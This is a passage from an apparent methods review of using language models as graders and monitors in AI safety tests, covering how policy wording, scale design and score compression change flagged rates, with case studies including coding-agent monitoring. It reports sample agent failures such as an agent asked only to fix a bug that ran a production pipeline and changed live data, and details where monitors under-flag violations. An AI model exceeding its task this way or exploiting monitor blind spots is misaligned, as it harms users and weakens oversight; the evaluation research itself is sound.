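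Equivalent rewrites flipped 2.7 to 3.7 percent of verdicts on clear transcripts for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and 3.3 to 4.0 percent on ambiguous ones, with the baseline flip rate subtracted. These graders are modestly sensitive to wording, but testers can't avoid the effect by choosing only clear-cut cases.

GPT-5.6-sol flipped no more often after an equivalent rewrite than when it graded the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues still treat the 31 percent of its flips that were "unreasonable" as a remaining failure. But that share counts every flip without subtracting the baseline, so many of these flips would probably have happened without any rewrite. They are evidence of randomness more than of sensitivity to wording.

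The same share dominates the team's summary measure, the Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × extra flips + 0.3 × wrong-way share + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

The wrong-way share is the proportion of strict-to-lenient flips that go from "safe" to "unsafe". Negative values for extra flips count as zero, as does a negative total. For GPT-5.6-sol the first two terms are zero, so only the unreasonable share lowers its score, which is 0.54. GPT-5.4-mini is more sensitive to rewording but scores higher, at 0.70. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect their own priorities and have not been validated against later grading errors.

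Their proposed reporting form, the Judge Card, is more useful than the score. It records:

- the grader model, its version and the date of the check
- the policy, its strict and lenient variants, and the transcripts used
- the temperature, the reply format and the rule for handling unreadable replies
- how often repeats disagree
- extra flips for each kind of rewrite, with confidence intervals
- strict-to-lenient flips in each direction
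- how flips divide between clear and ambiguous cases.

The template does not require a card to report the direction of the flips after equivalent rewrites, which anyone interested in the flagged rate would also want to know. A card also applies only to the policy used in the check. Under the first base policy, equivalent rewrites affected GPT-5.4-mini the least of the small graders. When the team repeated the experiment with a second base policy, they affected it the most, at 6.1 percent, while the effect on Claude Haiku fell to 0.5 percent.

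### When the policy contradicts the grader's training

A grader's scores can stay stable when the policy is reworded because the grader isn't applying the policy. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders, three of them built for safety work, with definitions that differed from what developers usually train models to treat as unsafe.

The base definition covers five categories, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation. Neutral information about most of these is safe, while promoting misinformation or supporting hate, for example, is unsafe. One variant made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of any category unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. The variants should have changed more than 15 percent of verdicts on 779 user requests in French,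 Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the graders changed about 5 percent on average.

When Alloula and colleagues removed the definition, average accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Good agreement with human labels under a conventional policy is therefore no evidence that a grader applies the policy it is given, because it may be applying a similar one it learned in training.

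Most of the graders could follow an unfamiliar rule if it did not conflict with their training. When told to treat mentions of ball sports as unsafe and everything else as safe, most correctly classified more than 95 percent of a set of harmless texts about sports and other topics. Llama Guard and Nemotron, two of the specialist safety graders, did much worse. Some of the general models also struggled to apply the sports rule to harmful requests, which they kept marking unsafe.

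The team then removed the word "safety" from the instructions and asked for category "1" or "2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe", with the same definitions. With this wording, the graders moved more than twice as far towards the expected number of changes. Accuracy improved in eight of the ten comparisons across the team's datasets. Under the variant that reversed the rules on self-harm and sexual content, average accuracy on the multilingual requests rose from 57.5 to 68.1 percent. Under the stricter variant, with the grader judging replies as well as requests, it fell from 68.4 to 49.4 percent. Neutral labels are therefore worth trying, but only with human labels to check the result.

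### Do the two findings conflict?

Weng and colleagues found that graders changed up to 71 percent of their verdicts when the policy changed, while Alloula and colleagues found that graders changed too few. Whether these findings conflict depends on how many verdicts should have changed.

Weng and colleagues counted a flip from "unsafe" to "safe" as correct because it went in the expected direction. But the four small graders also flipped 30 to 68 percent of their verdicts on clear transcripts, where the strict and lenient human labels agree. In a sample where about 10 percent of transcripts are ambiguous, as in ASSEBench, these graders would change 32 to 69 percent of verdicts, while the human labels would change for only about 10 percent of transcripts. This gap suggests that the graders changed too many verdicts, although Weng and colleagues wrote their own strict and lenient policies,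 and people applying those might have changed their verdicts more often than the human labels change.

One experiment found too much movement and the other too little. Both results imply that when a new policy changes the true rate, by changing which outputs count as violations, the flagged rate may not change by the same amount. If a stricter definition raises the true rate by 15 points and the flagged rate by only 5, the rate shift falls by 10 points.

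The kind of change probably explains part of the difference. An instruction to lean towards "safe" when in doubt applies to every transcript and doesn't conflict with any specific judgment about what is harmful, whereas an instruction to treat every mention of self-harm as safe requires the grader to reverse verdicts that its developer trained it to give. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the variant that made any mention of a category unsafe also tightened the policy in general, and the graders responded to it too weakly as well. The experiments also used different graders and different material, and neither tested both kinds of change on the same material.

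Alloula and colleagues gave their graders three neutral rewordings of the prompt and found that accuracy barely changed for most graders. This is compatible with the flipped verdicts that Weng and colleagues counted after rewording, because accuracy can stay constant if about as many verdicts become right as become wrong.

A tester can check this for a particular policy by having people label a few hundred outputs under both the old and the new wording. The grader should change its verdict on roughly the same outputs as the people did.

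### A verdict or a score

A grader asked for a verdict has to decide the cut-off itself. A word like "significant" in the policy acts as a cut-off, and the strict and lenient policies show how much can depend on it. If the grader gives a score instead, the tester can use human labels to choose the cut-off and can report results at several cut-offs without rerunning the grader. But compression and harshness then affect how many outputs reach the cut-off, as in the 1,000-transcript example above.

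A verdict also hides how close the decision was. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests methods for checking AI reasoning, turns these probabilities into a score:

score = probability of "yes" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

Two transcripts with scores of 0.55 and 0.99 would both normally get the verdict "yes", even though the grader gives them very different probabilities. The formula preserves that difference and gives the tester a cut-off to adjust. Only a comparison with human labels can show whether 55 percent of transcripts with a score of 0.55 are violations. The formula requires a model provider that reveals the probabilities.

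Testers can do something similar with a numeric scale by averaging the grader's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a grader gives a 60 percent probability to a score of 3 and 40 percent to a 4, its usual answer is 3, but the average is 3.4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared averaging with taking the most likely score, using four graders on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. With scores from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, it raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

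Most of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score in 17 percent of pairs, and the average was higher for the better answer in 72 percent of those. Asking the graders to reason before scoring narrowed the spread of probabilities and often removed the benefit. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, as a share of the scale, fell from 0.103 to 0.039. The method is therefore less useful for current graders, which usually reason first. Repeated scoring is an alternative when probabilities are unavailable, but it would add little for a grader like Claude Sonnet 4, which almost never changed its score in the repeats described earlier.

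These experiments measured whether graders ranked answers correctly, not whether the scores themselves were accurate. Averaging over a grader's score probabilities can worsen compression at the ends of a scale. If a transcript deserves a 1 and the grader gives 80 percent probability to a 1 and 20 percent to a 3, the most likely score is correct, but the average is 1.4. Small upward errors like this inflate the mean of a mostly harmless set. Averaging therefore suits a tester choosing which transcripts a person should read, but a tester reporting a mean should first check it against human scores.

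### How wide to make the scale

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce ties by replacing the 9-point scale with a 99-point one. When they used GPT-4o's most likely score, ties rose from 17 to 20 percent of pairs and accuracy fell from 84.0 to 81.7 percent. Ties fell from 16 to 3 percent when they instead took the probability-weighted average of the scores and rounded it to the nearest whole number.

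*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured absolute agreement instead of accuracy on pairs. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 only when two sets of scores match in level and spread as well as in order. The correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

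The team recommends a 0-to-5 scale, but the case against a 10-point scale is weak because the differences are small and the best scale varied between benchmarks. The human raters also agreed least with one another on the 10-point scale, so some of the difference may come from the reference scores. On ToxiGen, a set of potentially hateful statements and the benchmark closest to safety testing, agreement was 0.862 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.832 on the 10-point scale. The experiment allowed fractional scores throughout, so it tested the range of numbers, not the number of available steps.

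Converting scores from one scale to another can be unreliable. When the team rescaled each model's scores to a common range, agreement among that model's three sets of scores averaged 0.949 for ToxiGen but only 0.740 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. A tester who changes the scale halfway through a series of tests can't simply double the old scores to make them comparable.

### Order, labels and examples

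The way the prompt presents the scale also affects the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) had five graders score answers from 1 to 5, then changed how the prompt described the scores. On a benchmark of 2,780 answers, listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 24 percent of GPT-4o's scores and 46 percent of those from the small model Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18 percent of GPT-4o's scores, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 17 percent.

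These figures include ordinary variation between runs because the team, unlike Weng and colleagues, did not subtract a baseline. Most of the changes had little effect on the overall distribution of scores, except with Qwen3-8B. An individual score is therefore less dependable than the mean.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as descending order or letter grades, and advise against random order, but their results only weakly support this advice. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on the same benchmark was 0.567 in ascending order, 0.584 in descending order and 0.595 in random order, while letter grades lowered it slightly. The effects varied by grader. Using the same layout throughout a series of tests matters more than finding the best one.

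Examples with scores attached had a larger effect. The team began its research after noticing that one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In the experiment, adding a reference answer marked 5 changed about 46 percent of GPT-4o's scores. Reference answers marked 1 to 4 tended to pull several graders' scores towards the same number, which could create or worsen restriction of range. Those marked 5 gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people.

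It isn't clear how to apply this to a safety scale. A reference answer marked 5 shows what a good reply to the same question looks like. On a scale where high scores mean bad behaviour, the equivalent could be an example of either perfect conduct at the bottom or the worst conduct at the top. The two might pull scores in opposite directions. Testers who want to use examples should first measure how they affect the mean score and the flagged share.

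### Scoring one dimension per call

Petri scores all its dimensions together, which saves money but risks a halo effect. When researchers compared its scores for evaluation awareness (whether a model mentions that it is being tested) with human annotations, they changed the grader to score that dimension alone. They kept all the dimensions in the prompt when scoring "concerning", which is meant to be an overall judgement that draws on the others.

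Grading 362 transcripts on 38 dimensions takes 362 calls if the grader scores all the dimensions together, and 13,756 if it scores each separately. A reasonable compromise is to use separate calls for the few dimensions whose rates a tester intends to publish, and one combined call per transcript to explore the rest. Switching between methods changes how the dimensions are measured, so scores from before and after the switch may not be comparable.

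### The choices in order

1. **Write the policy, including what to do in case of doubt.** The default belongs in the policy because leaving it vague hands the most influential part of the cut-off to the grader. Removing version numbers and review notes costs nothing and avoids the extra flags they caused.
2. **Check that the grader follows the policy.** This matters most where the policy departs from common ideas of harm. Outputs that the policy treats unusually are the best test, because a grader relying on its training will get them wrong. If it does, neutral category labels or another grader may help.
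3. **Choose a verdict or a score.** A verdict suits a policy with a sharp boundary, such as whether an agent sent a file to an unauthorized recipient. A score suits behaviour that varies by degree, like flattery, and keeps the cut-off in the tester's hands.
4. **Set the cut-off with human labels, before seeing the results of the models under test.** Otherwise a tester could choose, even unintentionally, the cut-off that gives the most welcome result.
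5. **Choose the scale and describe its levels.** A short scale is easier to describe in full, and a long one preserves more differences only if the grader uses it. The descriptions on either side of the cut-off deserve the most care, since they decide which outputs count.
6. **Decide how many dimensions to score per call, and whether to average.** Separate calls reduce the opportunity for halo. Averaging over probabilities breaks ties, but it needs checking wherever the level of the score matters.
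7. **Fix the reply format and the treatment of unreadable replies.** Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed replies to 153 of 735 equivalent rewrites in the experiment by Weng and colleagues. Counting them all as flips would raise its extra flips from 7.6 to 26.6 percent. Dropping such replies from a flagged rate assumes that they contain violations as often as the others do.
8. **Run the finished prompt several times, along with a few equivalent rewrites.** The spread of flagged rates shows how much of a difference between two models could come from wording or chance. The tester can then freeze the prompt and publish it with the results.

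## Checking numeric scores for compression and harshness

A grader with a well-written, frozen prompt can still score harshly or compress its scores. Testers can check for both problems by comparing its scores with human scores for the same outputs.

1. Collect outputs from the whole scale. In the 1,000-transcript example above, a random sample of 100 would contain only about seven transcripts that deserve a 7 or more. Testers can add severe cases from other models or write some deliberately.
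2. Have at least two people score every output without seeing each other's scores.
3. Run the grader on the same outputs and average its scores at each level of the human score.
4. Fit a straight line. Its slope is *b*, and its height at the midpoint of the scale, minus the midpoint, is *a*.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the grader's scores by that of the human scores to get the spread ratio, and count how many of the available scores the grader ever gives.

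Suppose people gave each of the scores 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 20 transcripts, and the grader's averages were as follows.

| Human score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's average | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 |

The line has a slope of 0.57. Its value at 5.5 is 6.2, so the grader is harsh by 0.7 points. If the standard deviation is 2.01 for the grader's scores and 2.83 for the human scores, the spread ratio is 0.71. If the grader never gives a 1 or a 10, it uses eight of the ten scores.

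The slope and the spread ratio differ because

slope = correlation × spread ratio

In the example, 0.57 is 0.80 × 0.71. A grader whose scores are as widely spread as the human ones can still have a low slope if it often ranks transcripts differently from people. Stretching its scores would only make those differences larger.

With 100 transcripts spread evenly over the scale, and grader scores that typically fall 1.5 points from the fitted line, the slope has a margin of error of about 0.1. With 40 transcripts, it is 0.16. Each dimension needs its own check. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), one grader had a spread ratio of 0.58 for humour and 1.10 for relevance.

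### What correlation leaves out

Developers often summarize a grader's agreement with people as a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever the line's height or positive slope, and Spearman's compares only ranks. Neither changes if you add a point to every score or squeeze every score towards 5.5 by the same factor. A grader with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6 can therefore have the same correlation as one with no systematic error. Weighted kappa and mean absolute error are affected by harshness, but they don't show whether the grader is too harsh or too lenient.

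The validation of Bloom relied mainly on correlation with human scores. Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models grade the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the grader's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, and says this probably helped the two models. With only 40 transcripts, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.93.

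The team also sorted the transcripts into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often at the two extremes. This check is more useful than the correlation because Bloom's elicitation rate depends on the boundary at 7, but a badly compressed grader could still do well on it. With a slope of 0.6 and whole-number scores, only transcripts that deserve a 3 or a 7 change category. Those that deserve a 10 get an 8, which still counts as high. The check therefore gives some support to the elicitation rate and very little to the average score.

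In another of Bloom's checks, the elicitation rate separated nine of ten models prompted to behave oddly from their unprompted versions. The exception was the model prompted to promote itself, because the unprompted model really did so about as often. This confirms that the rate rises when a behaviour becomes more common, but nobody knew how much it should have risen.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, shows that graders can agree on the order of models but disagree on the size of the differences between them. Its two graders ranked the models nearly identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The worst model's score was 7.1 times the best model's with the first grader, but only 2.4 times with the second, which rarely gave a 0. In one group of 24 pre-registered tests, 22 were statistically significant with the first grader and 12 with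 the second. For both Claude models, the second grader's scores implied effects in the opposite direction. The paper therefore keeps its ranking but treats the effect sizes as specific to the first grader.

### Regression to the mean

Sorting transcripts by a single human score makes an accurate grader look compressed, because of regression to the mean. Human scores contain errors, and a transcript that received a 9 is more likely to have been scored too high than too low. The true severity of these transcripts is therefore below 9 on average, and an accurate grader's scores for them will be too. At the low end, its scores will on average be higher than the human ones.

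Suppose the true severities have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and each human score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so true differences account for 4/5 of the variance in the human scores. Among transcripts with the same score from rater 1,

average true severity = 4 + 0.8 × (rater 1's score − 4)

The table adds a second human rater, an accurate grader, and a grader that compresses scores towards 5.5 with a slope of 0.6.

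| Rater 1's score | Rater 2's average | Accurate grader's average | Compressed grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Measured against rater 1, the accurate grader has a slope of 0.8, and so does rater 2, who is not compressing scores. The apparent compression in a second human's scores therefore shows how much of the grader's apparent compression comes from rater 1's errors.

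To remove the artefact, a tester can still sort the transcripts by rater 1's score but compare the grader with rater 2. The compressed grader's average rises by 3.8 points from the top row to the bottom, while rater 2's rises by 6.4, which gives the correct slope of 0.6. The slope against rater 1 is 0.48. If only some transcripts have two human scores, the correlation between the raters on those transcripts estimates the 0.8, and dividing 0.48 by it also gives 0.6. Averaging the two human scores helps less, because it only raises the 0.8 to 0.89.

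All this assumes that the two raters make independent errors. That assumption is wrong if both misread the policy in the same way, or if one has seen the other's scores.

### Artefacts at the ends of the scale

A second rater cannot remove the distortion caused by the ends of a scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, a transcript that deserves a 1 can get a 2 by mistake but never a 0. Suppose a grader is right half the time and otherwise errs by one point, equally often in each direction, except where the scale prevents it. Its average score is 1.25 for transcripts that deserve a 1, 9.75 for those that deserve a 10, and correct at every other level. The line plotting average score against deserved score bends inwards at the ends although the grader has no general tendency towards the middle, so testers should check the average at each level as well as the slope.

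Harshness can also change with severity for this reason alone. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) treats a rating from 0 to 100 as an S-shaped function of an underlying judgement *J*, which has no limits:

rating = 100 / (1 + *e*^−*J*)

Raising *J* by 1 lifts a rating of 50 to 73 but a rating of 95 only to 98, so a grader that is equally harsh on every transcript would add 23 points to the first score and 3 to the second. In the paper's example, two influences that add up in *J* appear to reinforce each other in the ratings, where their joint effect is 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects. When someone checks whether a grader treats one model more harshly than another, equal harshness will look unequal if one model's transcripts lie near the middle of the scale and the other's near the bottom.

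*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) proposes repeating the ratings on a wider or unlimited scale and tying the endpoints to fixed reference cases, but it ran neither check. Repeating the analysis without the items near the end of the scale takes less work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this after finding that prior scores pulled graders' own scores down on a scale that stops at 5. The drops appeared larger near the top, but 50 of the 60 effects measured away from it were also negative, and the average across all 60 was −0.23 points, so the ceiling could not explain the whole shift.

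### Essay graders

The examples of harshness and compression in essay grading above come from Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters*, which also used a second human rater to check for regression to the mean. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam, three times each. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays, 350 from each of four sets. The provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth by then.

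On the Portuguese essays, the graders' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6), a span of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick had the same correlation, 0.53, although their averages were 149 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but its average was 147 points below the human average.

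The human scores came from essay-correction websites, which published one set of scores per essay and nothing about the raters. Each grader's absolute harshness is therefore uncertain, but the range of harshness across graders doesn't depend on the human scores. Repeated scoring would not have revealed the harshness, because most graders scored consistently from one run to the next.

Graders' harshness varied from one task to another. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays, scored the English ones too low by an average of 19 percent of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest on the Portuguese essays but ranked in the middle on the English ones. On the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five part-scores shifted the graders' scores by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations. Rewording the scoring guide barely changed the graders'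 order of harshness in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56). A tester who reuses an estimate of harshness after changing the prompt or the material may therefore correct scores in the wrong direction.

The evidence on compression is more mixed. The compression figures given earlier for the Portuguese essays come from sorting by a single human score. Regression to the mean inflates these figures, so Sunkavalli treats them as upper bounds. Two trained raters scored each English essay independently, so he could sort those essays by one rater's scores and measure the automated graders against the other's.

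The table shows the result for each English set. The last column shows, as a share of the scale, how the median grader's error changed with essay quality. A negative figure means compression, because the grader's scores fell further below rater 2's as the essays got better.

| Essay set | Average harshness of the 11 graders | Slope of the median grader's error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31% | −27% |
| 1 | 24% | −14% |
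| 2 | 14% | no compression |
| 8 | 8% | +8% |

All 11 graders compressed their scores on sets 1 and 7. The human placebo showed the opposite pattern on both sets, so errors in the first rater's scores cannot explain the compression. On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the graders exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays.

Across the rows, the graders compressed scores most on the sets where they were harshest, which suggests another explanation. Harshness could cause compression because scores can't go below the bottom of the scale. A grader can mark a strong essay down by 31 percent of the scale, but it can't take that much off an essay that already deserves nearly the lowest mark. A second rater would not reveal this artefact. Compression could also have lowered the averages, if most of the essays deserved marks in the upper part of the scale. Four sets are too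 few to decide between these explanations.

### Graders of coding agents

Grading essays is very different from grading safety tests. Rating hate speech is somewhat closer, and Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found that language models differed from people in both harshness and use of the scale when they rated it. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is closer still. Apollo, which builds monitors for AI agents, took real coding sessions by AI agents and had a model insert a failure into each, such as a leaked password or an unauthorized deletion. Sixteen graders then scored the severity of the failure in 2,904 transcripts on a scale from 1 to 10.

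Graders from the same company tended to err in similar ways. Claude models gave relatively low scores and often identified a violation but then discounted it, especially if the agent seemed to be doing local or internal development work. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 consistently scored above most other graders, but on average they were still at or below the reference. Gemini models varied more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored harshly regardless of context, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored moderate and severe violations too low.

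Two of the published examples show how harshness and compression can combine. In one, an agent committed a website token to a file after correctly noting that such tokens are public by design. In the other, an agent was asked only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and changed live data.

| Grader | Public token (reference 2) | Production pipeline (reference 8) |
|---|---|---|
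| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a cut-off of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both transcripts and the Claude models would flag neither. Apollo Research chose the examples to illustrate differences, so they are weak evidence of each model's usual slope.

Missed failures can also make a grader's average too low for severe cases. If a grader overlooks the failure in a quarter of the transcripts that deserve a 9 and gives them a 1, but scores the rest correctly, its average is 7. That looks like compression, but stretching the scores would not help, because the missed cases would stay at the bottom. Testers should therefore look at how the scores are distributed at each level. In this experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5's main fault was often failing to flag violations at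 all.

The main weakness of the experiment is that models also produced the reference scores. Several models assigned, reviewed and corrected each transcript's score in stages, with access to details of the inserted failure. The staff reviewed 100 of the scores by hand and found that 99 matched their intuitions. This supports using the scores as a rough guide, though a match seems to allow some leeway, since in the pipeline example the staff considered a 7 as justifiable as the reference score of 8. Only 45 transcripts had a reference score of 10, so there is little evidence about the very top of the scale.

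A second model would be a poor substitute for a second human as a placebo. The rank correlation between Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 was 0.93, higher than any grader's correlation with the reference. Errors correlated at 0.78 for some pairs of Claude models and at 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging across companies cancels some of these shared errors, but the placebo's errors need to be independent from the start.

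Apollo Research also reported both rank correlation and average absolute error. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation, while GPT-5.5 came closest to the reference scores, with an average error of 0.9 points.

### Clock drawings

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, the clinical study mentioned earlier, seems to offer the clearest case of compression. Doctors test for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock, then score the drawing from 0 (unrecognizable) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues had GPT-5 score 597 drawings, with roughly equal numbers at each human score. People had given 97 drawings a 0, and GPT-5 gave 57 of those a 1. People had given 100 drawings a 5, and GPT-5 gave 60 of those a 4. Because 92 percent of its scores were still within one point of the human score, a summary could make its grading look excellent despite the compression.

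With no second human score to use as a placebo, the team compared GPT-5 with an image model it had trained on human scores from the same source. The image model is a useful control because both models' scores are on the same scale and are compared with a reference containing the same errors. GPT-5 erred towards the centre on 34.0 percent of drawings, compared with 25.6 percent for the control. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the control's (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 therefore compressed scores more than the control, but by this measure the difference was small.

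Errors in the human scores may explain some of the rest. The 97 drawings were the only ones in a test set of roughly 12,700 that human scorers gave a 0. When a score is that rare, a few mistaken 0s on drawings that deserved a higher score can make up a noticeable share of the total.

GPT-5 apparently could not tell the drawings that deserved a 4 from those that deserved a 5, or at least not in the way the human raters did. It gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues cite the 26 as evidence that GPT-5 recognizes extreme cases but avoids extreme scores. However, a grader that merely avoided the top score would still give it more often to the best drawings.

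The team's other experiments fit this reading. When the prompt included 30 scored examples, five at each level, the share of 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly rose from 22 to 52 percent, and the share of 0s rose from 35 to 41 percent. The team also removed the medical language, in case it had made the model cautious, and the share of 5s scored correctly fell to 5 percent. Compression decreased as the prompt gave more information about what each score meant, at least at the top of the scale.

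### Why an uncertain grader compresses its scores

Compression can be the most accurate way to score under uncertainty. Suppose the evidence in a transcript equals its true severity plus a random error. The true severities have mean *m* and variance *T*, and the errors have variance *E*. A grader starts at *m* and moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the evidence:

score = *m* + *k* × (evidence − *m*)

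Its average squared error is then

(1 − *k*)²*T* + *k*²*E*

The first term is the cost of moving too little, and the second is the cost of trusting noisy evidence. The total is smallest when

*k* = *T* / (*T* + *E*)

The fraction *k* is below 1 whenever the evidence is noisy. On average, the grader's scores then rise by only *k* points for each point of true severity, so its slope is *k*. The same fraction produced the 0.8 in the discussion of human error.

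This example uses a mean of 4, and a variance of 4 for both the true severities and the errors, so the best *k* is 0.5. The last column assumes that severities and errors are normally distributed.

| | Average squared error | Standard deviation of scores | Share at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| True severities | – | 2.0 | 6.7% |
| Score follows the evidence, *k* = 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 14.4% |
| Most accurate score, *k* = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7% |
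| Score with the right spread, *k* = 0.71 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 6.7% |

The grader that is most accurate on each transcript reports only a quarter of the severe cases, while one that takes the evidence at face value reports more than twice the true share. Setting *k* to 0.71 gives the right share but makes the scores slightly less accurate, so maximizing the accuracy of each score would not lead to that value.

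Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested GPT-5-mini in a setting where they could calculate the ideal amount of shrinkage. Online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. The model learned how a worker did on one random page, and that workers averaged 42.5 percent with a standard deviation of 15.5, and had to estimate the worker's result over all ten pages. Its ratings almost exactly followed the line

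rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

A worker with 90 percent on the page got a rating of about 67, and one with 10 percent got about 25. A worker with 42.5 percent would get a rating of 42.5, so the model shrank its ratings towards the workers' average rather than the middle of the scale, 50. The slope of the line relating ratings to scores was close to ideal. Human supervisors with the same information had a similar average slope, 0.57, but were much less consistent. When no bonus depended on the rating, the model's error was about 9 points smaller than theirs.

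Even if the shrinkage were exactly ideal, the ratings would be too narrowly spread, with a standard deviation of about 11 instead of 15.5. If we again assume a bell curve, 3.8 percent of workers would have true scores of 70 or more, but only 0.7 percent would be rated that high.

In a safety test where most transcripts are harmless, the average severity is near the bottom of the scale. An uncertain grader that took this into account would score severe cases much lower, closer to that average. Telling a grader how rare a behaviour is could therefore make its individual scores more accurate but its count of severe cases less accurate.

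When Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1 to 5, it gave about 60 percent of them the middle score, "meets expectations". They then told it to reserve a 1 for the worst fifth, but it gave a 1 to only 0.2 percent. It used the upper scores much more freely. Uncertainty does not fully explain this pattern, because simple shrinkage towards the middle would not produce such an imbalance.

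In another experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality and a second instance rated them. With the "meets expectations" labels, the second instance's ratings rose by 0.73 points per level. When it rated five applications together and was told to sort them into fifths, it gave each score to close to 20 percent of them. This improvement may not carry over to safety tests. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* notes that showing several cases at once can also encourage a rater to spread its scores across the scale, so five equally harmless transcripts might get five different scores.

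To distinguish shrinkage due to uncertainty from a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, testers can group transcripts by the grader's score and average the human scores in each group. If the grader shrinks its scores only as much as its uncertainty warrants, the transcripts it scored 7 deserve a 7 on average. If it habitually compresses scores toward 5.5 with a slope of 0.6, they deserve an 8. Random errors in the human scores largely cancel in these averages, so one rater is enough. The sample must contain severe and harmless transcripts in the same proportions as the real test, or be weighted to match, because too many severe transcripts would raise every average.

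If a grader compresses scores out of habit, stretching them makes both the individual scores and the distribution more accurate. When the compression comes from uncertainty, stretching can correct the distribution only by making individual scores less accurate.

### Whether training concentrates the scores

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models pick up people's reluctance to give extreme ratings because companies train them partly on human preferences between answers. Rilke and Sliwka suspect instead that models learned this reluctance from the text they were trained on, where people seldom judge leaders very harshly. Neither study tested its explanation.

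The most direct evidence comes from Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*. They compared four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models scored translations and grammatical corrections from 0 to 9. After tuning, their scores often piled up around 8, however the human scores were distributed. Kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak, rose from 0.27 to 128 for Gemma's scores of English-to-German translations.

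The effect depended on the model and the task. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammatical corrections but in only 15 of the 28 on translations. On translations, it rose for Gemma in all seven language pairs and for Qwen 2 in only one. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the untuned models' wider range of scores may come from answering almost at random, so these models are an imperfect baseline. Tuning improved the correlation with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons.

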